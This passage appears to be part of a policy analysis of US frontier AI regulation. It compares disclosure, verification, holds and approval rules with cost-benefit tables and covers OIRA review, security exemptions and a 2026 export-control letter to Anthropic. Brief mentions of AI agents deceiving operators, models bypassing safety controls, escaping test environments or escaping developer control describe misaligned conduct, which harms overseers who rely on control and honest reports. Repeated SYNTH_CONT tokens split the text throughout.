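Publication and incident reporting would cost the least. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Disclosure reduces risk only if customers, investors or officials act on what they learn. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers also engage at least one independent evaluator.

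Two proposals in Congress are about as strict as the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Its sponsors have released only an outline. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would let states add stronger protections.

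Under Senator Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that national security specialists might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. The framework leaves penalties undecided, so nobody can yet estimate how well developers would comply.

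Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

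The strictest option is to require approval before sale, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, developers could not sell an advanced system until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

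Liability, insurance and fees would put a price on risk instead of prescribing safeguards. If insurance were compulsory, most of the premium would be a transfer, because it would pay victims' claims, while inspections and paperwork would be real costs. A fee works well for pollution because a regulator can measure emissions. Nobody can measure a model's catastrophic risk that way, and a fee on computing power would charge careful and careless developers the same rate.

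| Option | What drives its cost | Risk it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Staff and auditors that companies choose to pay for | Failures that would embarrass a company or lose it customers |
| State laws alone | Compliance with each state's duties | Weak or missing frameworks, mainly at large developers |
| Publication and incident reporting | Staff time | Dangers that outsiders could act on if they knew about them |
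| Yearly audits | Auditors' fees | Companies that break their own frameworks |
| Licensed verifiers | Verifiers' fees, developers' staff and security; delay if corrections must come before release | Frameworks that are too weak even when companies follow them |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Compliance staff and outside checks; delay under emergency orders | Serious and immediate dangers from frontier models |
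| Cantwell's framework | Government specialists and continuous testing | Help with weapons, deception and escape from test environments |
| Amodei's outline | Slower research and blocked training runs | AI that improves itself faster than people can check it |
| Approval before sale | Delay to every new model | Dangers that a test can find before release |
| Liability and insurance | Lawyers, inspections and insurers' capital | Harms small enough for a developer or insurer to pay for |

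A milder option can be worse than the no-action baseline if it removes protection that already exists. In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

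Preemption can have the same effect. The June draft of the Great American AI Act restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because of its sweeping preemption.

Some options also depend on unfinished work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its evaluations, comparable reports and audits all rely on methods that do not yet exist. A performance standard has the same problem. Commerce could require that no more than 1 in 100 attempts get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, but it would first need a test that developers could not simply train for.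 One useful alternative is therefore to keep the same duties but have developers report first and meet the standard once a reliable test exists.

### Three options, step by step

This example compares three options: publication and incident reporting, licensed verification, and verification with a power to hold back a model until its developer fixes a serious weakness. The costs come from the earlier estimates. The first option costs $20 million a year: $16 million for frameworks and tests, $1 million for reports and $3 million for Commerce's staff. The second is the example rule, which costs $145 million. The third adds one three-month hold every two years.

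The benefits include only avoided losses from AI-assisted epidemics. If AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, and each epidemic causes a loss of $835 billion, the expected loss is about $7 billion a year. The share of this risk that each option removes is invented, except for the second option, which uses the earlier central case.

| Option | Risk removed | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Net benefit | Extra cost | Extra benefit |
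|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and reporting | 1% | $20 million | $70 million | $50 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Licensed verification | 4.5% | $145 million | $315 million | $170 million | $125 million | $245 million |
| Verification with holds | 10% | $645 million | $700 million | $55 million | $500 million | $385 million |

*Extra cost and benefit are measured from the row above, or from the baseline for the first row.*

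All three options do better than the baseline, and the strictest reduces risk the most. But adding holds to verification costs another $500 million and yields $385 million in additional benefits, so verification without holds is the best choice on these figures.

Commerce might not be free to choose holds anyway. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, federal officials may restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. A developer could argue that a regulation holding back models is an emergency order without the safeguards, which include a hearing where the commerce secretary must justify the restriction. Commerce might answer that it was requiring developers to fix ordinary weaknesses, which need not pose an imminent risk.

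### Why ranking the options is harder than justifying one

The best option changes with the baseline risk, even if the shares of risk removed stay the same.

| Yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24% | No rule |
| 0.24% to 0.43% | Publication and reporting |
| 0.43% to 1.1% | Licensed verification |
| Above 1.1% | Verification with holds |

Some rule is worthwhile across the whole range of 0.5 to 2 percentage points suggested earlier. The evidence does not settle which one, because the two studies of AI-assisted epidemics put the added risk at 0.85 and 1.2 points, on either side of the line between verification and holds. (They also assume different death tolls, which would move the line.)

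Even if Commerce knew the baseline risk exactly, it would still need to know how much more risk each option removes than the one before. At a baseline risk of 0.85 points, the benefits of publication cover its costs if it removes just 0.3 percent of the risk. Holds are worth adding only if they raise the share removed from 4.5 percent to at least 11.6 percent. No study of audits or inspections can establish whether the share with holds is 10 or 12 percent, yet that difference reverses the ranking.

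Commerce can narrow the problem because verification with holds and verification alone share several uncertainties. Both cover the same developers, and fixing a given weakness prevents the same amount of harm under either. The main difference is how many weaknesses developers fix. For holds to be worth adding, verification with holds would have to remove about 2.6 times as much risk as verification alone. If risk falls in proportion to the number of serious weaknesses fixed, that is impossible once developers voluntarily fix more than about 39 percent of them. Commerce could learn that percentage from verifiers' reports within a year or two, long before anyone could measure a change in the number of catastrophes.

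In a simulation, Commerce should use the same random draw of the shared inputs for every option. It could then report how often each option came out best. Separate ranges for each option would overlap so much that readers might think the choice hardly matters.

Counting the largest disasters would favour almost any stricter option, just as it let almost any rule pass the break-even test. The LEAP forecast of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity implies an expected American loss of about $386 billion a year, assuming the event kills exactly a tenth of Americans. Holds would then be worth adding if they removed an extra 0.13 percent of the risk. Commerce should therefore use mid-sized disasters to rank the options as well.

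### Where to set the thresholds

Under the earlier assumptions, the verification duty adds about $18 million a year in costs beyond the baseline for each developer it covers. In the central case, the rule cuts a covered developer's risk by 7.5 percent. With an expected loss of $7 billion a year, verifying a developer is worthwhile only if that developer accounts for at least 3.4 percent of the total risk.

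Commerce could exempt a company below that level by using its power to raise the thresholds. It could not extend verification to the four smaller developers in the example, though doing so would be worthwhile if they together accounted for about 14 percent of the risk. The analysis should still include that option to show any net benefits lost because of the limit on Commerce's power.

A laboratory's revenue and spending only roughly indicate how dangerous its AI is. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework, audit and verification requirements. It might still build one of the most capable models and use it internally, where a loss of control could begin. Basing the tiers on spending alone would close that gap, but Congress would have to change the bill.

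Companies may also try to stay just under a threshold. This is probably a minor problem at the top tier, where verification and the related security would cost a company about $29 million a year before subtracting the baseline. That is less than 1 percent of its minimum AI spending, and few companies would limit their growth to avoid it. A power to hold back models would give them a much stronger reason to stay under the threshold.

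A threshold based on what a model can do would track the risk more closely. Cantwell's framework would apply closer oversight to systems that have dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. But someone has to test a model to learn whether it meets the threshold. Commerce could recommend combining the two approaches, using computing power to decide who must run a short test and the result to decide who needs a verifier.

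### Acting now or waiting

The Circular treats delay as a separate alternative. If more information is coming and some costs are irreversible, the agency should count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting now. It should also count the harm that may happen during a delay.

Suppose verification is equally likely to remove 0.5 or 8.5 percent of the risk, and Commerce will know which after a year. The rule loses $110 million a year in the first case and gains $450 million a year in the second. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, acting now and repealing the rule if it fails is worth $2.195 billion on average. Waiting a year and adopting the rule only if it works is worth $2.025 billion. Waiting is better only if developers' unrecoverable start-up costs exceed $340 million. Most of the example rule's costs are yearly salaries and fees, so start-up costs that high seem unlikely unless Commerce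 requires isolated data centres.

This comparison overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the evidence will arrive without a rule, but nobody can learn how well licensed verifiers work until some exist. It also overstates the value of acting, because agencies seldom repeal rules promptly and Commerce could not repeal duties in the statute. A fixed date for reviewing the regulations would help with the requirements Commerce controls.

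The same reasoning applies to AI itself. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that raises growth in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. After a disaster, some sectors may be unable to give it up, so the damage continues. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually at first and speed up later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because being stuck with a dangerous technology would do more harm.

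Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt new technology too quickly when they do not pay for all the damage it causes, and that applying the same regulation to every sector generally does not fully correct this. This favours options that restrict the riskiest uses first. For example, a limit on AI agents in power grids would not affect translation software.

Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety when the disasters in question are rare. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous technology has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, three years without one reduce the probability that the technology is dangerous to 1.4 percent. If the annual chance is 1 percent, three such years reduce that probability only to 9.7 percent. For rare catastrophes, waiting is therefore useful mainly if someone uses the time to test the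 technology.

Amodei's waiting period would give testers that time, but its cost depends on how much it slows research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14 days could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level once rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months.

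If those longer waits delayed all of AI by their full length, the loss would be about $155 billion to $230 billion a year, assuming, as before, that AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth. The true cost would be lower, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. To justify the full loss, the waits would have to remove roughly 40 to 60 percent of the $386 billion expected loss implied by LEAP's experts. If the risk were ten times higher than those experts think, a reduction of 4 to 6 percent would be enough. The case for a mandatory wait therefore depends much more on the probability of the largest disasters than the case for verification does.

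### Comparing costs without pricing lives

An agency that can count a benefit but does not want to put a dollar value on it can use cost-effectiveness analysis to compare alternatives by, for example, their cost per death avoided. OMB listed more emphasis on this method among the main changes it made in 2003. The final 2023 version dropped the requirement to use it and encouraged agencies to use cost-benefit analysis as the more informative method, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). The reinstated text again requires cost-effectiveness analysis for major health and safety rules.

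AI-assisted epidemics would cause about 500 expected American deaths a year in the example.

| Option | Deaths avoided a year | Average cost per death avoided | Cost per extra death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and reporting | 5 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Licensed verification | 22.5 | $6.4 million | $7.1 million |
| Verification with holds | 50 | $12.9 million | $18.2 million |

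Choosing the lowest average cost per life saved would favour publication, although verification saves more than four times as many lives at a reasonable price. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* warned of this bias when OMB adopted the requirement, because each further level of protection usually costs more than the last. The average for holds is also misleading because it is below the $14.2 million value of a statistical life, even though each extra life saved costs $18.2 million.

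The extra cost per death prevented is therefore the better figure, but Commerce would have to set a limit on that cost before it could use the figure to choose an option, and that limit would in effect be a value of a statistical life. The method also counts only deaths, so it leaves out other harms, such as a loss of control over AI in which no one dies.

Above all, cost-effectiveness analysis does not help with the hardest estimate, which is how many deaths each option prevents. It avoids putting a dollar value on a life, but that value is among the better-established numbers in the analysis. Commerce could instead use a measure closer to the safeguards, such as the cost per serious weakness fixed. Verifiers could record that directly, although one weakness may matter a thousand times more than another.

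Cost-effectiveness analysis is most useful once Congress or Commerce has set the goal. If a framework must halve an attacker's chance of getting help with a pathogen, and a developer can do that with either $10 million of account monitoring or $30 million of extra training, Commerce can recommend monitoring without knowing how likely an attack is.

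## National security routes around OIRA review

Commerce could avoid part of this work if its rule counted as a national security measure. How much would depend on the legal basis it chose, because different laws and orders govern OIRA review, public comment and the cost cap.

### What each exemption removes

*Executive Order 12866* excludes rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", so they don't go to OIRA and need no regulatory impact analysis. But rules on importing or exporting "non-defense articles and services" do go to OIRA, even if they concern foreign affairs. Weapons on the State Department's munitions list count as defense articles, but commercial products with military uses, which the Commerce Department controls, don't. Export controls on chips or AI models therefore normally need review.

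The exclusion doesn't mention national or homeland security, and the Department of Homeland Security sent OIRA its rules on border documents and body scanners even though both were meant to stop terrorists. A president could spare an AI rule from review without the exclusion, because OIRA's administrator can exempt whole categories of rules or waive review of a single one, and nobody can enforce the order in court.

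The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires public comment, so OIRA can't waive it. The APA exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and this exemption doesn't exclude export rules. In early 2025 the Secretary of State declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function under the APA. An agency can also skip advance comment if it has "good cause", for instance because the delay would be contrary to the public interest.

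The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes Commerce's export controls, exempts Commerce's actions under it from the APA's provisions on notice and comment and on court review. An exporter can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but not simply that a control is arbitrary.

The cost cap has its own security exemption. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) exempts regulations issued for a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function. Clark's guidance to agencies narrowed the exemption for security rules by requiring a cost-benefit analysis showing that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has good cause to skip notice and comment. An agency therefore has to analyse both costs and benefits to qualify, even though the cap applies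 only to costs. A shorter route is a request from the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy, which the OMB director must grant.

| Exemption | OIRA review | Public comment | Cost cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866: military and foreign affairs | Removed, except for procurement and non-defence trade | Still required | Probably removed, since the cap mainly counts rules that are significant under this order |
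| APA: military and foreign affairs | Still required | Removed | Still applies |
| APA: good cause | Still required | Removed before the rule takes effect | Still applies, but good cause helps to qualify for the security exemption |
| Export Control Reform Act | Still required | Mostly removed, along with most court review | Still applies |
| Executive Order 14192: security | Still required | Still required | Removed |

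*Effect of each exemption on its own.*

The example rule would fit these exemptions badly. Licensing verifiers and setting minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks are domestic regulation, even if the dangers include weapons. The House bill also orders Commerce to follow section 553 of title 5, the APA's notice-and-comment provision. Commerce's lawyers could argue that using the military exemption would comply with section 553, because the section contains it. A court would more likely conclude that Congress named the section because it wanted the public to comment.

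Courts have also read the exemption narrowly. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington struck down an asylum rule because the government had skipped notice and comment without showing that the rule involved foreign affairs directly enough, even though it concerned people crossing a border.

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to Mills, it would make developers give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Because the agency is part of the military, it could claim a military function for its testing rules much more easily than Commerce could for its licensing rules.

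### The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the AI diffusion rule a week before President Biden left office. The rule tightened controls on advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. It took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, although the bureau gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. The public could comment only after the rule had taken effect.

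The official record marks the rule as significant, the category OIRA reviews. The docket lists 67 comments and no supporting documents, so it contains no separate regulatory impact analysis.

The rule's rescission involved even less procedure. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The bureau said it would formalise the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

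For the next year, exporters were subject to a diffusion rule that was still law but that nobody enforced. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office whether the press release fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. GAO responded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the press release was itself a rule, because it suspended the licensing and reporting requirements for everyone, and that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

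A replacement, the final rule "AI Action Plan Implementation", had reached OIRA by late February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's public agenda of planned rules had listed the rescission as "Other Significant", one step below the economically significant rules that need a full analysis. That category seems too low for controls on such a large trade. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, and a 0.1% change in those sales would exceed the $100 million threshold.

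Other security rules from the same period came with more analysis. GAO recorded that the bureau prepared a cost-benefit analysis for its rule on connected vehicles. GAO's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* notes that Commerce did the same for a rule on foreign technology suppliers. GAO also reported that the Justice Department prepared a full regulatory impact analysis for its rule on giving countries of concern access to sensitive personal data. These rules restrict what companies in the United States may buy, sell or share, so they are closer to the FRONTIER Act regulations than a chip export rule is. They show that an agency can justify a rule on security grounds and still publish an analysis.

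### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

In 2024, Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry and collect information for national defence. President Biden had directed the department to use the act this way in *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

The Defense Production Act replaces the APA's procedure with a lighter one. An agency must allow at least 30 days for public comment, unless urgent circumstances make that impracticable. Commerce allowed 30 days for its reporting rule, half of what Executive Order 12866 recommends. The notice estimated the hours that companies would spend on reporting but did not include a full regulatory impact analysis. The rule counted as significant because it was novel, but its cost, roughly $1 million a year, was far too low to require a full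 analysis.

In January 2024, before Commerce proposed the rule, the White House announced that the department was using the Act to make developers report their safety test results. Directly demanding the results from a few companies was faster than issuing a rule, and it gave the public no chance to comment.

The Act would be a weak basis for the rest of the example rule. It lets the government ask how a company tests its models, which is different from requiring it to test them, and doesn't clearly allow Commerce to license verifiers. Congress also renews the relevant part for only a few years at a time. The 2024 proposal also relied on an executive order, and Commerce never finalised it after the next president revoked that order.

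### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that Commerce has often used these private letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that public restrictions often follow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying such controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

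Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mills puts the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls and announced the decision in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

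The letter did not need OIRA review, however much it cost, because Executive Order 12866 covers only statements of general applicability, not an order to one company. The APA's definition of a rule, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*, covers statements of "general or particular applicability". Executive Order 14192 uses the APA's wider definition, and Clark counts an administrative order toward the cost cap if it works like a significant rule. Unless the security exemption applies, a letter like this one could in principle need ten repeals to offset it, even though it needs no analysis.

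The letter did not go through an interagency review either. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). A review might have caught the biggest practical problem, that a ban on foreign users would also cut off American ones.

Lutnick gave little evidence for the restrictions. His letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, but described the problem as minor and common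 to other companies' models. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

If, as in the earlier example, a three-month hold on one model costs society $1 billion, the 18-day suspension would have cost roughly $200 million, twice the threshold for a full regulatory impact analysis. To justify that cost, the suspension would have had to cut the chance of an $835 billion epidemic by about 1 in 4,200. Lutnick may have believed it did, but nothing required him to say so.

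The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from listed countries, while the letter covered nearly every foreign national. Lutnick also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

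It is also unclear whether letting foreigners use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce treats handing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. But under Commerce's rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay seems right to me on this point.

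The essay also considers whether Commerce could have used the diffusion rule's category for model weights, but rejects this because the bureau had rescinded the rule. If GAO is right, the category still existed in June 2026. But it covered the weights themselves, so it would not have settled the question about access.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may have nothing left to decide. The government had meanwhile negotiated with Anthropic, and Lutnick wrote in the June 26 letter that Anthropic had committed to work with officials on protocols and standards for the models. He gave no details. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) had already raised the question of what the action meant for the rest of the AI industry, but other developers could learn little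 from a commitment they couldn't read.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The House bill would give the commerce secretary a more formal version of this power. An emergency order applies to one developer, so it would not go to OIRA or need a regulatory impact analysis. The secretary would have to explain in writing the facts and main reasons for finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to estimate its probability or customers' losses from the order.

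The bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods for making one, so a secretary could avoid the requirement by never publishing any. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

The secretary could also issue a provisional order before making the finding, based only on a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice to the developer if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. Disobeying either kind of order can cost $10 million a day.

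The June suspension lasted 18 days. Provisional orders under the bill can last 45, so it could have happened under the bill without a published finding or an ordinary court challenge. Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing, but the controls might have ended before the secretary had to decide the case. Congress would at least have received a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days. Final orders have much stronger safeguards. The secretary must publish them, with any necessary redactions, and a federal court can set them aside as arbitrary.

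The bill would bar even the president from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, and a developer could sue to enforce the ban. A future secretary might try to avoid it by writing another export control letter about foreign spies that omits the word "catastrophic". A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the letter.

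An emergency order can also specify the safeguards a developer must have before releasing or using a model. If the secretary sent the same order to all six very large developers, the orders would work much like a general rule. Clark's guidance could then bring them under the cost cap, and the developers could argue that Commerce had made a rule without notice and comment. The secretary would also have to make a new finding of imminent risk for each developer every 90 days, which would be hard to sustain for routine requirements such as yearly audits.

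### When speed is worth it

For the example rule, review and comment could be worth the delay they cause. In the earlier comparison, licensed verification had a net benefit of $170 million a year from preventing AI-assisted epidemics, so skipping review and comment to start 240 days sooner would be worth about $112 million. If they raised the share of risk the rule removed from 4.5 to about 4.7 percent, the improvement would make up for the delay within ten years, ignoring discounting. An improvement of that size seems plausible, since engineers at several companies would read the draft and point out requirements that don't work.

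Speed matters far more when the danger is close. Suppose officials learn that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an $835 billion epidemic in the next 45 days. Suspending the model would prevent an expected loss of $835 million and cost about $500 million by the earlier estimate. Waiting for OIRA review and public comment would lose the whole benefit because the 45 days would pass first.

Secrecy is also valuable, because officials shouldn't publish a working method for getting past a model's safeguards while the model is still available. But this doesn't justify hiding the whole case for the restriction. Commerce could publish how large it assumed the risk was and what it expected the restriction to cost, and keep the technical details in a classified annex.

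Export controls also don't cover much of what the example rule is for. They limit who may receive a model but don't make it safer. A developer could comply by checking its customers' citizenship and still sell an unsafe model to Americans. An AI system could escape its developer's control inside an American data centre without any export.

Restrictions imposed this way are also easy to undo, as the Anthropic letter and the Defense Production Act proposal showed. An administration that wanted to repeal an ordinary safety rule would have to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. Officials can weaken that protection by not enforcing a rule, as they did with the diffusion rule. But the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general seek penalties from very large developers that break the verification requirements, even if federal officials stopped doing so.

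## How OIRA and the courts could stop the rule

A Commerce rule that went through the ordinary rulemaking process would go to OIRA twice, as a proposal and as a final rule, and would then probably face a lawsuit. Uncertain probabilities alone are unlikely to defeat it at OIRA or in court. OIRA is more likely to weaken or delay the rule because the White House doesn't want it, and a court is more likely to strike down part of it because Commerce didn't explain an assumption.

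### What OIRA can do to a rule

Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists four possible outcomes of a review: OIRA can clear the rule as it stands, clear it with changes, or return it with a letter, or the agency can withdraw it. Clearance with changes is the most common outcome, and even a small change could remove much of the rule's effect. For example, OIRA could clear the rule after persuading Commerce to make verifiers' corrections advisory instead of mandatory.

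OIRA can also delay a rule. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* explains that OIRA can extend its 90-day review limit once, by up to 30 days. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts the typical review at about two and a half months. Even at that pace, two reviews and public comment would take longer than the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline allows. OIRA also sometimes exceeds its limit. It held a proposed rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease in construction workers, for about two and a half years from February 2011.

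OIRA rarely rejects a rule outright. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules under review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1 percent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 449 rules that OMB reviewed in 2025. At those rates, agencies would have withdrawn about 27 of them and OIRA would have returned at most four. Returns have been more common under some administrators. John Graham, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, returned 14 rules in 2001, with public letters explaining why, but only four in 2002.

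The 6 percent figure is an imperfect measure of OIRA's power. It leaves out rules that agencies weakened or dropped because they expected OIRA to object, and it includes some that agencies later revised and resubmitted.

### How much the analysis matters

Agencies issue many rules with very little analysis. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, writes that agencies often ignore several of the Circular's requirements and that some analyses of major rules contain no quantified benefits at all. Robinson can't tell whether the main cause is a lack of data, time or skill, weak enforcement by OMB, or a fear of undermining policies the administration wants.

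Agencies also often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. OIRA's staff can then improve the document but have little basis for changing the policy. They have more influence over narrow technical rules with good data, where the analysis may show that a different standard is clearly better. A good analysis from Commerce could therefore make it easier for OIRA to weaken the rule. For example, mandatory holds cost more than they saved in the earlier comparison, which would give OIRA a specific reason to remove them.

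When the analysis and the president's wishes conflict, the president usually wins. Bridget Dooling, who used to work at OIRA, has written that its staff call this "getting rolled". The president can block a rule that the analysis supports or push through one that it doesn't. In September 2011 OIRA returned an EPA rule on ozone because President Obama had asked the agency to withdraw it, even though EPA had spent years on the science. An AI rule would therefore depend largely on whether the president who signed the FRONTIER Act also wanted strict regulations under it. A president might sign the bill mainly to override state laws and prefer the weakest regulations that would satisfy it.

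### OIRA since 2025

OIRA now treats repeals more favourably than new rules. Its October 2025 memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, set a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviewing most deregulatory actions and 14 days for reviewing repeals of "facially unlawful" rules. A new AI rule would still be subject to the 90-day limit. According to DLA Piper (2025), the memo also encourages agencies to ask OIRA when a repeal needs a cost-benefit analysis, and directs them to repeal facially unlawful rules without advance comment. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes the memo's statement that slow procedure "places significant burdens on this Administration's agenda".

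OIRA would also have to divide its attention between the AI rule and many others. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules. At its 2025 pace, OIRA, an office of roughly 50 people, would need more than a year and a half to review that many.

Critics say that agencies now leave major benefits out when they repeal rules. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, makes this charge in general terms, and Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, calls EPA's claimed savings from repealing environmental rules a house of cards. Two other analyses put numbers on the problem:

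- EPA projected net benefits from scrapping vehicle emissions standards. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors turns them into a net loss of $670 billion.
- Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of harm from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

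These critics mostly supported the rules in question, so their estimates deserve some scrutiny too. But Government Executive (2026) found experts across the political spectrum who agreed that the administration had overstated its success in cutting regulation. It also quotes George Washington University's regulatory centre, which found that OIRA "gamed its methodology" to produce its ratio of 129 to 1.

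OIRA's recent record suggests that a weak analysis won't stop an action the White House wants. But OIRA might not be as lenient with a new restriction on AI companies. It could ask Commerce to leave deaths from AI out of the total because they are uncertain, which would leave almost no numbers in the analysis except the costs.

### What courts expect from an uncertain analysis

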